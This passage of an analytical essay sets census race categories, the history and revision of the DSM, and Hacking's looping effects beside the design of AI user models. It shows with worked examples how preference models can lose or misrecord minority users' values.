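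The second Trump administration has kept the standard in force but delayed its implementation. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) moved the deadline for agencies' action plans from September 2025 to March 2026, and the deadline for full compliance from March to September 2029. It later extended the deadline for the plans to March 2027 (Office of Management and Budget, 2026). In May 2026 the Census Bureau, which had planned to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, said it would keep using the 1997 standard.

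Neither office explained the reversal to Talking Points Memo, but two weeks later the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB's current director, Russell Vought, published its objections. It argued that officials can't set racial targets or defend racially drawn voting districts unless the government first sorts people by race, and that finer categories encourage more of both. These policies do depend on the categories, but so does showing that a lender or a school discriminates.

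### The proposal to stop asking

In September 2026 the administration went further and proposed dropping race and ethnicity from the 2030 census. The same rule would bar a question on sexual orientation and leave most noncitizens without green cards out of the count that allocates seats in Congress. The main reason given in the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) is that the count's constitutional purpose is to allocate those seats, so it "should be colorblind", and questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" could distort it. The Bureau also says that a shorter form might persuade more people to respond and that existing government records can replace some questions.

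Another argument for not asking is that once the government has recorded who belongs to a minority, a later government may use the record against them. In the Second World War, officials used 1940 census data to help round up Japanese Americans. In 1943 the Bureau also gave the Secret Service names and addresses, which historians established only in 2007.

Critics reply that if the government removes a category, it also removes the evidence of unequal treatment. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) illustrates this with heart disease, which killed about 85,000 Black and 520,000 White Americans in 2023. From those numbers alone, it looks like a much bigger problem for White people. To compare the risks, researchers must divide the deaths in each group by the number of people in it:

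death rate = deaths in the group / people in the group

Researchers calculate a group's death rate by dividing the number of deaths recorded on death certificates by a population count based on the census. They also adjust for age, because White Americans are older on average, and this requires a count of people of each age in each group. After the adjustment, the Black death rate is 21 percent higher than the White rate. This difference would be much harder to show without the population counts.

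Rates of arrests, loans and school suspensions work the same way, and the numerator and denominator have to use matching categories. Voting rights cases also need counts for very small areas. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, told the Bureau that it depends on reliable census data to investigate complaints and win such cases.

If the census stopped asking about race, experimenters could still detect discrimination by sending employers identical applications under different names, and the American Community Survey could still ask about race. But that survey covers only a sample of households, and the Census Bureau adjusts its results to population estimates based on the census. The Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026) say that governments would have no comparable source covering the whole population. They also doubt that the question is much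 of a burden, since the census form is very short and the Bureau has not historically required people to answer every question.

Even without a race question on the form, the Bureau could classify people by race using government records. A person's recorded race could then depend on what someone else had written down, much as it once depended on enumerators. Contreras reports that civil rights advocates object to this, and that the Bureau hasn't said whether records would replace people's own answers in 2030.

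The ban on asking about sexual orientation is different, because no census has ever asked about it directly. NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the 2020 form came closest, by asking couples living together whether they were of the same or the opposite sex. In *The 2030 Census is in Trouble*, Anderson (2026) asks what problem the ban is meant to solve. In practice, the ban would keep a future Bureau from adding the question without first changing the rule.

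The comment period on the proposal closed on 2 November. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal, counted 149,928 comments. An outside analysis of the first 52,424 that the Bureau published found that 86 percent were opposed, though people who write in are not a representative sample. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) lists 153 House Democrats against the rule and 45 House Republicans for it. In early December 2026 the rule was still a proposal. The Bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later. Congress has the final say, and a president who takes office in 2029 could try to reverse the plan.

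### An open question in Brazil

Every American list starts with categories that officials chose. Brazil's 1976 national household survey instead began by asking people to name their colour in their own words, and then had them choose from the official list of white, black, brown (*parda*) and yellow. The open question produced more than a hundred terms (the usual figure is 136), including "coffee with milk" and "tanned from the beach".

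About 95 percent of people described themselves with one of six or so terms, and the other terms all came from the remaining few percent. The total number of terms is therefore misleading by itself, though it is famous as proof that Brazilians don't think in a few racial categories. But the official categories had a serious gap, since roughly a third of people called themselves *morena*, which wasn't one of them.

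In 1993, the anthropologist Marvin Harris and colleagues argued that Brazil's census should replace the category *parda* with *morena*, because people used that word themselves. *Morena* can describe a white woman with dark hair or a woman with dark brown skin. The sociologist Edward Telles replied that such a broad word would hide inequality between lighter and darker Brazilians. People can prefer a category that poorly reflects how others treat them. Brazil's census institute kept *parda*.

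### Caste in British India

British officials in India ran regular censuses from 1881 that recorded caste. Householders gave the name of their caste, and officials sorted the many thousands of names into groups. In 1901 the census commissioner, Herbert Risley, also had castes ranked by local opinion of their standing. Caste associations responded by petitioning for a higher rank or a more respectable name. The petitions that reached the Bengal office for the 1911 census weighed more than 50 kilograms.

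Historians disagree about how far the census hardened caste. Bernard Cohn, an anthropologist and historian, argued that it led Indians to see their own customs as a fixed system that they could describe and defend. Nicholas Dirks went further in *Castes of Mind* (2001), arguing that British rule turned caste from one identity among many into the main way of describing Indian society. Susan Bayly gives Indians a larger role in *Caste, Society and Politics in India* (1999), which shows caste distinctions spreading and sharpening in the eighteenth century as new rulers, merchants and scribes found them useful. Norbert Peabody, in a 2001 article, described seventeenth-century household lists from the kingdom of Marwar that counted people by caste.

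Marwar's lists show that the British did not invent counting by caste. The British census could still have had an effect, because it published rankings that covered a whole province, whereas Marwar's were local tax lists. The petitions are better evidence of whether it did, though they came from organised groups that also wanted jobs and schooling, and they contain little about marriage or daily life in a village. The best-supported reading is that the census strengthened and standardised divisions that already mattered.

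### What carries over to user models

Developers of user models face the same four choices and often make them by default. The system usually fills the enumerator's role. When it records that the woman with the sick father dislikes direct answers, the entry is an inference about her that she may never see. Multiple answers are easier to handle, since a preference model can give each person a weight on every dimension. Residual categories are rarer in user models than in censuses, so developers often lack the warning that the Bureau got when millions of people ticked "some other race".

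The argument about evidence also applies to user models. Suppose 2 percent of users judge family advice by duties to kin, and an assistant satisfies 40 percent of them and 90 percent of everyone else. Overall satisfaction is 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 40 = 89 percent, which is only one point below 90 and gives the developer no reason to worry. To find the gap, the developer must be able to tell which users belong to the 2 percent, whether from the user model or from a separate survey. Collecting that information carries a risk, because a record of people's family or religious values can be misused, as the 1940 census was.

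Much of what keeps census lists short doesn't apply to user models. A census form has room for only a few boxes, and statisticians want the same boxes every decade so that they can measure change. A user model can hold 32 dimensions or thousands, and they don't have to be the same for every user. Sixteen years passed between the Bureau's first work on a combined question and the 2024 standard, but a developer with suitable data could add a dimension for duties to kin the next time it trained the model. It would still need enough evidence from each user to estimate that user's weight on the new dimension.

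A developer can remove a dimension just as easily, usually without telling anyone. Census categories are published, opened to public comment and revised on a regular schedule. The Census Bureau still abandoned the new question for its 2027 survey, but it had to say so in a public filing, and reporters and civil rights groups found the notice within weeks. Developers seldom publish anything comparable when they retrain a user model, so if the new model omits a user's concern, that user may notice only that the answers have become less helpful.

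## How diagnostic categories were chosen and how people respond to them

The standard American list of mental disorders began as a way to classify asylum patients for the census. In 1918 the body now called the American Psychiatric Association (APA) drew up a manual of 22 categories with the Census Bureau's backing. Kawa and Giordano (2012), in *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, trace the growth of its successor, the DSM, from 102 categories in 1952 to 265 in 1980. Clinicians, researchers, insurers and criminal courts use the DSM, both in the United States and elsewhere.

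A diagnosis resembles an entry in a user model more closely than a census category does. An expert infers it from what a person says and does, and it then affects how others treat that person. A diagnosis also implies that something is wrong with the person.

### Committees and checklists

Committees of experts decide what goes into the DSM. For DSM-5 (2013), work groups made up mainly of psychiatrists each reviewed the research on one set of diagnoses and proposed changes, and a task force oversaw them. *Why Should People with Lived Experience Be Included in the DSM Revision Process?* (Gagné‐Julien and Friesen, 2026) reports that the APA also posted its drafts online for the first time and received about 13,000 comments. The APA did not publish the comments, and outsiders mostly can't tell whether the work groups took them seriously.

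The first two editions of the DSM described each disorder only loosely, so two psychiatrists could easily disagree about the same patient. McNally (2011) explains in *What Is Mental Illness?* that few of them minded because followers of Freud gave much the same therapy to everyone and treated symptoms as clues to a personal conflict, so the diagnosis made little difference. Diagnosis began to matter once researchers found that certain drugs and therapies worked better for some conditions than for others. Insurers and the federal government were also losing patience with a profession that couldn't agree on its diagnoses.

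The third edition, DSM-III, replaced the descriptions with checklists in 1980. For each disorder it listed the symptoms, how many a patient must have, and often for how long. It left out theories of causes so that a Freudian and a biologically minded psychiatrist could agree that a patient was depressed even if they disagreed about why.

In the current edition of the DSM, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, and one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. 227 sets of symptoms meet this rule, and two patients who meet it may share only one symptom. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, said that the committee settled on five because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". The psychiatrist Awais Aftab repeats the remark in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) and points out that doctors instead base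 the threshold for high blood pressure on the risk of heart disease.

### What the field trials found

Before each recent edition of the DSM, the APA has run field trials to see whether clinicians agree when they use the draft criteria. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes the latest trials, which took place at 11 academic centres. Two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately, at most two weeks apart, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed as they normally would and then filled in a computerised checklist.

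The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of patients the two clinicians agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on if they assigned diagnoses at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | Researchers' label |
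|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | very good |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | very good |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | very good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 | unacceptable |

The figure for depression is worse than it may look. On average, about 30 percent of patients at the four adult sites that studied it received the diagnosis. Two clinicians who each diagnosed 30 percent of patients at random would agree on 0.3² + 0.7² = 58 percent of them. A kappa of 0.28 means that the clinicians agreed on about 69.8 percent, since (0.698 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.28. Most of that agreement is on patients whom neither clinician diagnosed with depression. If one clinician diagnoses depression, the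 chance that the other does too is κ + 0.3 × (1 − κ), or about 50 percent. For post-traumatic stress disorder, which about 44 percent of patients at the two sites that studied it were diagnosed with, the same formula gives about 82 percent, using that disorder's kappa and 0.44 in place of 0.3.

The criteria for depression hadn't changed since the previous edition. The researchers blame the disagreement on the mixture of problems that most patients have. One clinician may record depression, anxiety, alcohol use and post-traumatic stress in the same person, while another decides that post-traumatic stress covers everything. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, adds that the criteria for depression include both gravely disabled patients and many people who never seek treatment. Agreement also varied by site, with a kappa for bipolar I disorder of 0.73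 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

Psychiatrists disagreed about how low a kappa was acceptable. The trials' designers had said beforehand that they would accept one between 0.2 and 0.4, because diagnoses in other branches of medicine are often no more reliable. Veterans of the DSM-III trials replied that their kappas had averaged 0.66. The designers answered that the old figures were imprecise and probably inflated.

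According to Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, the APA substantially revised or dropped the three diagnoses with unacceptable results. Depression and generalised anxiety remained official diagnoses. Clinicians diagnose both frequently, though two who see the same patient often disagree on the diagnosis.

Patients who rated their own depression on a graded scale were more consistent, scoring above 0.6 when they repeated the rating. The comparison isn't fair, because one person repeating an answer is more likely to agree than two people forming separate opinions. Still, the result suggests that some of the disagreement comes from forcing a graded condition into a yes-or-no answer.

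Even a kappa of 1 would not establish construct validity. The field-trial researchers give the example of fever, which any two doctors can confirm with a thermometer but which does not indicate a single disease. To test validity, researchers look for other evidence, such as whether people with the diagnosis follow a similar course, respond to the same treatment or have relatives with the same condition. Reliability also does not show that a condition is a disorder, since psychiatrists in 1960 could probably have agreed very well on which of their patients were homosexual.

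### The removal of homosexuality

The first DSM classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, traces the view behind these labels to the psychoanalyst Sandor Rado, who held that heterosexuality was the only biological norm and that homosexuality was a phobic avoidance of the other sex, caused by poor parenting. Freud, by contrast, had written that homosexuality "cannot be classified as an illness".

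Rado's followers drew their evidence from their own patients, and some other theorists studied prisoners. Alfred Kinsey instead surveyed thousands of people who weren't psychiatric patients, and 37 percent of the men reported some homosexual activity. Psychiatrists had been calling homosexuality extremely rare, but later estimates put the share of people who are homosexual at 1 to 4 percent. Clellan Ford and Frank Beach showed that many cultures did not forbid homosexual behaviour and that it was common in other animals. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave psychological tests to 30 gay and 30 heterosexual men, none of them patients, and found no more sign of disturbance in one group than in the other.

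Most American psychiatrists ignored this work. Some gay organisations had also accepted that homosexuality was an illness, which seemed kinder than calling it immoral. Others blamed the diagnosis for much of the stigma they faced, and in 1970 and 1971, soon after the Stonewall riots in New York, activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings. The association responded by giving them a platform, and at a 1971 panel called "Gay is Good", Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings described what the diagnosis did to people. They returned in 1972 with John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist who appeared in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because he feared for his career.

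Spitzer, then working on the APA's nomenclature committee, attended a secret meeting of gay psychiatrists and decided he wanted to help them. He went through the other disorders in the manual and concluded that nearly all regularly caused distress or impaired a person's ability to function, while homosexuality often did neither. When colleagues replied that homosexuality was still less than optimal, he answered that religious fanaticism, racism and male chauvinism were too, and nobody listed them as disorders.

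Historians give different accounts of the next step. Drescher writes that the nomenclature committee agreed with Spitzer. Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets*, say that Spitzer expected to lose in that committee, so he bypassed it and won the support of three other committees. In both accounts, the Board of Trustees then voted on 15 December 1973 to remove the diagnosis.

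Psychoanalysts who opposed the decision gathered 234 signatures and forced a referendum of the whole membership. About 10,000 psychiatrists voted by post, and 58 percent upheld the trustees' decision. The losing side, which had asked for the vote, then argued that a vote couldn't settle a scientific question. They also complained that only a quarter of those eligible had voted. That is hard to reconcile with 10,000 ballots, since it implies about 40,000 eligible voters, slightly more than the APA's entire membership today.

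The APA replaced the old entry with "sexual orientation disturbance", which applied to people who were distressed by their attraction to the same sex and wanted to change it. DSM-III renamed this "ego-dystonic homosexuality". Drescher notes that the new diagnosis made attempts to convert gay people look legitimate, and presumably allowed therapists to bill insurers for them. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height had a disorder too. The APA removed the diagnosis in 1987.

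### Politics or an unnoticed value judgment

Opponents saw the 1973 decision as a surrender to a mob, and some facts support that view. The protests determined its timing, which new data can't explain, since Hooker's results were more than a decade old. Spitzer also sympathised with one side and, if Zachar and Kendler are right, avoided a committee that might have stopped him.

But those results were old because psychiatrists had ignored them. The evidence for keeping the diagnosis was poor because it came from people seeking treatment, who are troubled whatever group they belong to. The protesters got the experts to look at better samples.

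Better samples couldn't settle the matter alone. If a psychiatrist defines heterosexuality as the healthy outcome, no test result from a contented gay man can count as evidence against his view. That definition was a judgment about how people ought to live, but psychiatrists had been treating it as a clinical finding. Spitzer's test of distress or impairment involves a value judgment too, but he stated it openly and applied it to every disorder. One weakness of the test, which carried over to the successor diagnosis, was that some gay people's distress came from the stigma that the diagnosis supported.

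The view that outsiders exposed a value judgment fits the record better than the view that politics overrode science, provided that "outsiders" includes gay psychiatrists who were already in the profession. Zachar and Kendler compare the case with the astronomers' 2006 vote on Pluto, which also involved late manoeuvres, petitions and complaints about turnout. They conclude that groups of scientists normally compete for authority. When a decision can't wait, they argue, informed experts should make it after consulting widely, in a way other scientists accept as fair.

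The activists knew what to protest against because the category was named in a published book. Someone misdescribed by an unnamed dimension in a preference model doesn't have that advantage.

### The 2026 roadmap

On 28 January 2026 the APA published five papers on the manual's future. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes to rename it the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, on the ground that its purpose is no longer to supply hospital and census statistics. A clinician would assess each patient in four domains:

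- context, such as poverty, culture, physical illness, daily functioning and quality of life
- biology, including genetics, brain imaging and blood tests
- diagnoses, which could be broad ("psychosis") or specific, with a rating of severity
- symptoms that occur across many diagnoses, such as anxiety

The planners illustrate this with a patient who has prolonged grief, post-traumatic stress and alcohol use disorder. Her record would include the three diagnoses and the severity of each, along with her low income, the threat to her job, her childhood abuse, an overactive amygdala on a brain scan, and her general anxiety. The biological domain would be nearly empty for most patients, because Alzheimer's disease is the only condition with markers good enough for routine use.

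Parts of the plan have precedents in earlier editions of the DSM. DSM-5 already had graded measures of symptoms, but in a section that readers took to be optional. In Psychiatric Times' *Is a New DSM Necessary, and How Should It Look?*, Miller likens the context domain to the separate "axes" for physical illness, social stress and functioning that DSM-IV contained and DSM-5 abolished in 2013. The APA would be restoring these in a new form.

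It also wants to update the manual online in regular cycles instead of every 15 years or so, but has set no date for the new version. The planners say they will treat people with lived experience of mental illness as experts. A member of the planning committee told NPR that earlier editions had not included enough voices (*It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, carried by WBHM).

It is unclear how much these people will decide. One patient representative currently sits on the committee that steers revisions, and none sit on the committees that review the evidence. The APA kept patients off the DSM-5 work groups because it thought their subjective reports conflicted with an objective process. Spitzer, whose own 1973 proposal had followed a meeting with gay psychiatrists, later dismissed calls to include patients as "politically correct nonsense". Gagné‐Julien and Friesen argue for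 including them, but warn that patients in similar projects often felt they were there for show, or never learned what became of their work.

Veldmeijer, Batstra and Van Os (2026), in *The DSM needs more than revision*, call the planned patient participation "consultative rather than constitutive", meaning that patients would comment on a design that experts had already settled. They propose keeping a few broad categories for insurance and planning, and having clinician and patient work out the rest in conversation. They admit that the outcome would then vary from one clinician to another, which is the problem the checklists were meant to solve.

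Aftab welcomes much of the plan but finds it inexcusable that none of the four domains covers personality, attachment or other psychological traits, which therapists use every day to decide how to treat someone. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026) objects that the planners largely neglect validity. Adding domains lets clinicians record more, but it doesn't establish that the diagnoses in the third domain correspond to distinct conditions.

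### Looping effects

A gay man is affected by whether people around him regard his attraction as an illness, whereas Pluto, as Zachar and Kendler observe, was not affected by whether astronomers called it a planet. The philosopher Ian Hacking built a theory on this contrast. In *Making Up People*, published in the London Review of Books, he defines the looping effect, in which investigators classify people, the people change as a result, and the classification no longer quite fits them. In *Kinds of People* (2006), a British Academy lecture, he calls people classified this way "moving targets".

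One of Hacking's main cases is multiple personality. In the early 1970s a few sensational patients attracted attention in the United States, and some clinicians began to look for others like them. Unhappy people learned from therapists, books and television how someone with the condition behaved, and some came to experience themselves that way. DSM-III made the diagnosis official in 1980. The early patients had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was around 17. Clinicians came to expect many personalities, and their therapy encouraged patients to find more. In 1994 the APA rewrote the diagnosis and renamed it dissociative identity disorder. Times Higher Education's *Tossed in an acronym salad*, a review of Hacking's book on the subject, describes dramatic growth in the numbers of both patients and the therapists who supported them.

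Clinicians who believe in the condition say instead that they had learned to recognise patients whom others had missed. This could explain the growing number of cases, but it is a weaker explanation for the growing number of personalities in each patient.

Hacking took looping to show that kinds of people differ fundamentally from natural kinds such as copper or tigers. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, disagrees, arguing that bacteria, for example, change in response to what doctors do to them but are still a natural kind. Hacking answered such examples by saying that bacteria don't know how they are classified, whereas people can act on the description. Cooper disputes his claim that people need the classification to act in the relevant way.

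Tsou (2025) accepts that feedback occurs but denies that it always changes what is being classified. Some conditions stay stable however people react to the label, and classifications of them can still support reliable predictions. A man who learns that he has Alzheimer's disease may retire early and avoid his friends, but his reaction does not stop proteins from accumulating in his brain. These objections weaken Hacking's general claim about human beings but leave the multiple personality case mostly intact. They suggest that anyone who suspects a loop should ask which of a person's traits could change in response to a label.

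A feedback loop can also keep a category stable. In *Capricious Kinds* (2020), Laimann argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to whether human kinds are stable, because feedback that stabilises a kind also causes problems for researchers. If people come to resemble their label, it will predict their behaviour increasingly well, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it was accurate from the start.

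*Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?* (Veldmeijer and van Os, 2026) describes how a diagnosis changed one patient's behavior. Veldmeijer sought help for anxiety caused by isolation during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a clinician diagnosed autism. He was relieved at first and began to arrange his life around the diagnosis. He gave up teaching when he could, stopped receiving unplanned visitors, and rested in his hotel room several times a day when he visited a city. He had done none of this before. Each change would have looked to an observer like further evidence of autism, but the changes left him more isolated and more anxious. After about half a year he had the diagnosis removed from his record. This is one man's testimony and can't show how often such things happen. Other people find the same diagnosis a lasting help.

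### Profiles that confirm themselves

A user model can create a loop of this kind even if the user never learns what the model contains. Suppose an assistant keeps two tallies for each user, one for long answers and one for short, both starting at 1. It chooses the length of each answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the tallies, and adds 1 to the matching tally whenever the user accepts the answer. Suppose also that one user doesn't care about length and accepts every answer.

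Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. The share of long answers eventually settles at a random level, with every level from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Two users with identical tastes can end up with opposite profiles, each backed by thousands of genuine acceptances. An early mistake also tends to last. If the assistant misreads one choice at the start, so that the tallies stand at 2 to 1 in favor of long answers, long answers have a 75 percent chance of ending up in the majority.

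Many real systems compare two answers instead of counting acceptances, but the same thing can happen there. Once the model records that the woman with the sick father likes long answers, the assistant may offer her only long ones, and her choices between them give no evidence about whether she prefers long answers. A developer can prevent this by sometimes offering answers that don't match the profile.

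In these examples the user's tastes stay the same and only the data are misleading. Hacking's looping effect requires the person to change as well. The woman might start asking for long answers because those once mentioned her family. Or she might stop asking about her family, and then nothing she did would contradict the profile.

Research on advertising suggests that profiles can change how people see themselves. In experiments that Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Walker Reczek published in 2016, some participants believed that an advertiser had chosen an advert for them because of their browsing. When the product was environmentally friendly, they came to think of themselves as greener and were more willing to give to an environmental charity. This happened only when the profile had some connection to their past behaviour. The participants believed they had been profiled,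 so the result may not apply to people who don't know that they have been.

An experiment with an AI assistant would have to distinguish changes in users from changes in the data about them. Researchers could give some users, with their consent, a profile that was wrong in one respect, let everyone use the assistant for a few weeks, and then ask all of them to choose between the same unpersonalised answers. If the misprofiled users chose differently from the rest, they would have changed, but if only their stored profiles differed, the feedback loop would have affected just the data.

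### Why categories become hard to change

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), treat classifications as infrastructure, like pipes or railway gauges. Once other systems depend on a set of categories, hardly anyone notices it except the people it doesn't fit. Changing it then means changing the forms, software, rules and records built around it, or fitting the new categories to the old ones.

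The DSM is in this position. Zachar and Kendler point out that astronomers could have left Pluto's status undecided, but psychiatrists have patients to treat, and insurers need codes to process claims. Researchers recruit volunteers for drug trials by diagnosis, so changing a definition makes new results hard to compare with old ones. These practical constraints help explain why the definition of depression was kept despite a kappa of 0.28.

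They also affect the new roadmap. Its planners want clinicians to be able to make a broad diagnosis such as "depression" when they know too little to be specific, and expect to record it under existing codes such as "unspecified depressive disorder". Aftab objects to the word "unspecified" because earlier editions of the manual treated diagnoses with that name as almost second-class, even though clinicians use them often. In *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis* (2026), Aftab complains that a manual supposedly based on practical needs and expert agreement is too bureaucratic to include a condition that clinicians need it to name.

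A developer can change the dimensions of a user model far more easily as long as only one system uses them, but other systems may come to rely on them too. Suppose a company uses the same profiles to choose ads, test new models and compare this year's users with last year's, and also lets people take their profiles to other services. Adding a dimension for duties to relatives would then mean changing all of those systems or translating the new dimension back into the old ones, much as the APA plans to do with its codes.

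## What happens to a value that has no dimension

When a user model has no dimension for duties to kin, the woman with the sick father still chooses answers based on those duties, and her choices still go into the data. How those choices affect the model depends on which dimensions it does have, how many people share her view, how the developer pools their choices, how hard the developer trains the assistant to score well, and which answers she is offered. Each of these factors can cause her value to be lost or misrecorded in a different way, and fixing one problem often doesn't fix the others.

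### Translation into a correlated dimension

Suppose the woman rates family advice only by how well it honours duties to kin, and the model records only directness. Suppose also that in the answers she rates, the two correlate at −0.6 (on a scale from −1 to 1), because answers that take her brothers seriously tend to reach the recommendation later. If both features have a mean of zero and a variance of one, the linear fit of her ratings on directness gives her a weight of

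w = Cov(kin duty, directness) / Var(directness) = −0.6 / 1 = −0.6

The model therefore records that she dislikes directness, though she is indifferent to it. The assistant then drafts an answer that is both direct and dutiful, scoring +1 on each feature. The answer is worth +1 to her, but the model predicts −0.6.

*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves the general rule for effects that add up. If X is the recorded feature and Z the missing one, the model estimates the effect of X as

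f(X) + E[g(Z) | X]

which is the true effect of X plus the average effect of Z among cases with that value of X. For the woman, the true effect of directness is zero, and the average effect of kin duty is −0.6 times directness. The theorem is about least-squares fits to ratings. A logistic fit to her choices between pairs would give a different number, but it would normally still be negative.

A model that omits a relevant dimension can be biased even if everyone who supplies the data judges fairly. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of a scoring rubric for applicants that omits public service, which women may do more often than men. Recorded features that differ between men and women then stand in for public service, which can bias the model by gender. Prejudiced decisions in the training data can produce the same pattern, and the paper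 notes that the two causes are often hard to tell apart.

Accuracy figures don't reveal the mistake either. If the differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution, a model that represents the woman as disliking directness correctly predicts 1/2 + arcsin(0.6)/π of her choices, or about 70 percent. The other 30 percent are the pairs in which the more dutiful answer is also the more direct one. A developer who sees 70 percent could easily conclude that directness matters to her.

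The correlation may also disappear once the assistant acts on it, since an assistant can become less direct just by adding padding. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined 2,500 of the human comparisons behind four preference models and found that some surface features were more common in the answers people chose. It warns that a model can turn such a modest correlation into a much stronger preference.

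### Loss in compression

Developers who learn dimensions from choices, as in LoRe, keep only a few, which all users share. Suppose 90 users give directness a weight of 2 and kin duty a weight of 0, and another 10 do the reverse. The developer keeps one factor, a single direction along which users can differ, and picks the one that retains the most squared weight. A factor for directness retains 360 of the total 400 (90 × 2² + 10 × 2²), or 90 percent.

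Each of the ten then has a weight of zero on the only factor. For them, the model computes a utility difference of zero between any two answers, so it gives each answer a probability of σ(0) = 0.5, which is chance. The erasure is complete, and a developer who saw that one factor retained 90 percent of the squared weight might reasonably keep only that factor.

A group's influence on the factor depends on its size times the square of how strongly its members care. If the ten had weights of (0, 6), they would also account for 360, and kin duty would tie with directness. A small group's value can therefore survive compression, but its members have to care three times as much to match a majority nine times their size.

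Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, prove a similar result for recommender systems, which suggest items such as books or videos based on many users' ratings. In their model, a majority and a minority like entirely different items, and the system stops adding factors once the next one is too small to be worth learning. If the cut-off falls between the weakest majority factor and the strongest minority factor, the system keeps all the majority's factors and none of the minority's, and it recommends popular items to minority users. With the 100 users above, the two factors have sizes of √360 and √40, or about 19 and 6.3, so any cut-off between those numbers would drop the factor for the ten minority users.

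Fedorova and colleagues also tested this on reading histories from Goodreads. A language model trained on them mostly recommended popular books, even to readers who preferred niche ones. The researchers then simulated a campaign in which 80 percent of mainstream readers added niche books to their records. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved, and overall accuracy fell very little. According to their theory, such a campaign stops working if participants overdo it, because the system starts to treat them as members of the minority. It also requires the majority to know what the minority is missing.

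In *The Price of Fair PCA*, Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018) studied principal component analysis, the standard method of compressing data into a few factors. On several real datasets, it represented one group less accurately than another, including in a comparison of women and men. This can happen even when both groups are about the same size.

A developer can choose the factor differently. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) studies a rule that compares each group's loss with its loss under its own best factors, then protects the group with the largest difference. For the 100 users, applying this rule fully would mean choosing a factor halfway between directness and kin duty. Everyone would get weights of (1, 1), both groups would lose half their squared weight, and the total retained would fall from 90 to 50 percent. Adding a second factor would avoid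 any loss for either group.

The 90-to-10 example assumes that the developer compresses the weights as they are. If she first subtracts the average weights, (1.8, 0.2), a single factor can describe both groups exactly, because any two points lie on a line. This stops working with a third group. Suppose that 80 users care only about directness, ten only about kin duty and ten only about religious observance, all with a weight of 2. After subtraction, the best single factor still gives the 80 their correct weights, but it treats the other 20 as one group and gives each of them a weight of 1 on kin duty and 1 on religious observance, a combination that no user has.

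### Pooling over an unrecorded difference

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the model's data, such as what each rater values. They prove that when there is hidden context, a single scoring function fitted to everyone's choices ranks options by Borda count (each option's average chance of beating another), as Halpern and colleagues also explain. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely to come up, and a model that can give each option any score.

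Suppose 55 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

Under Borda count, B gets the highest score, although most people put A first and A beats both other answers head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the method's known failures.

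In this example, leaving out the difference between the two groups helps the minority. The 45 percent get their first choice and the 55 percent get their second. If the model recorded who belonged to which group, it could give A to the majority, and only they would gain.

The minority's advantage depends on C being an option, though. Nobody puts C first, but if the developer removed it, A would beat B by 55 to 45. The majority could also get its way by lying. If all of them claimed to prefer C to B, A would win with 1.10, against 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport in this way.

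Their own example turns out badly for the minority. A company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention the grants less. If 80 percent of customers lose 1 unit of utility from an answer about the grants and 20 percent gain 10, the average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, yet the answer wins only 20 percent of its comparisons. The minority did well in the three-answer example because its first choice was the majority's second. Poor students' preferences don't overlap with the majority's in this way, and their choices don't show how much they need the information.

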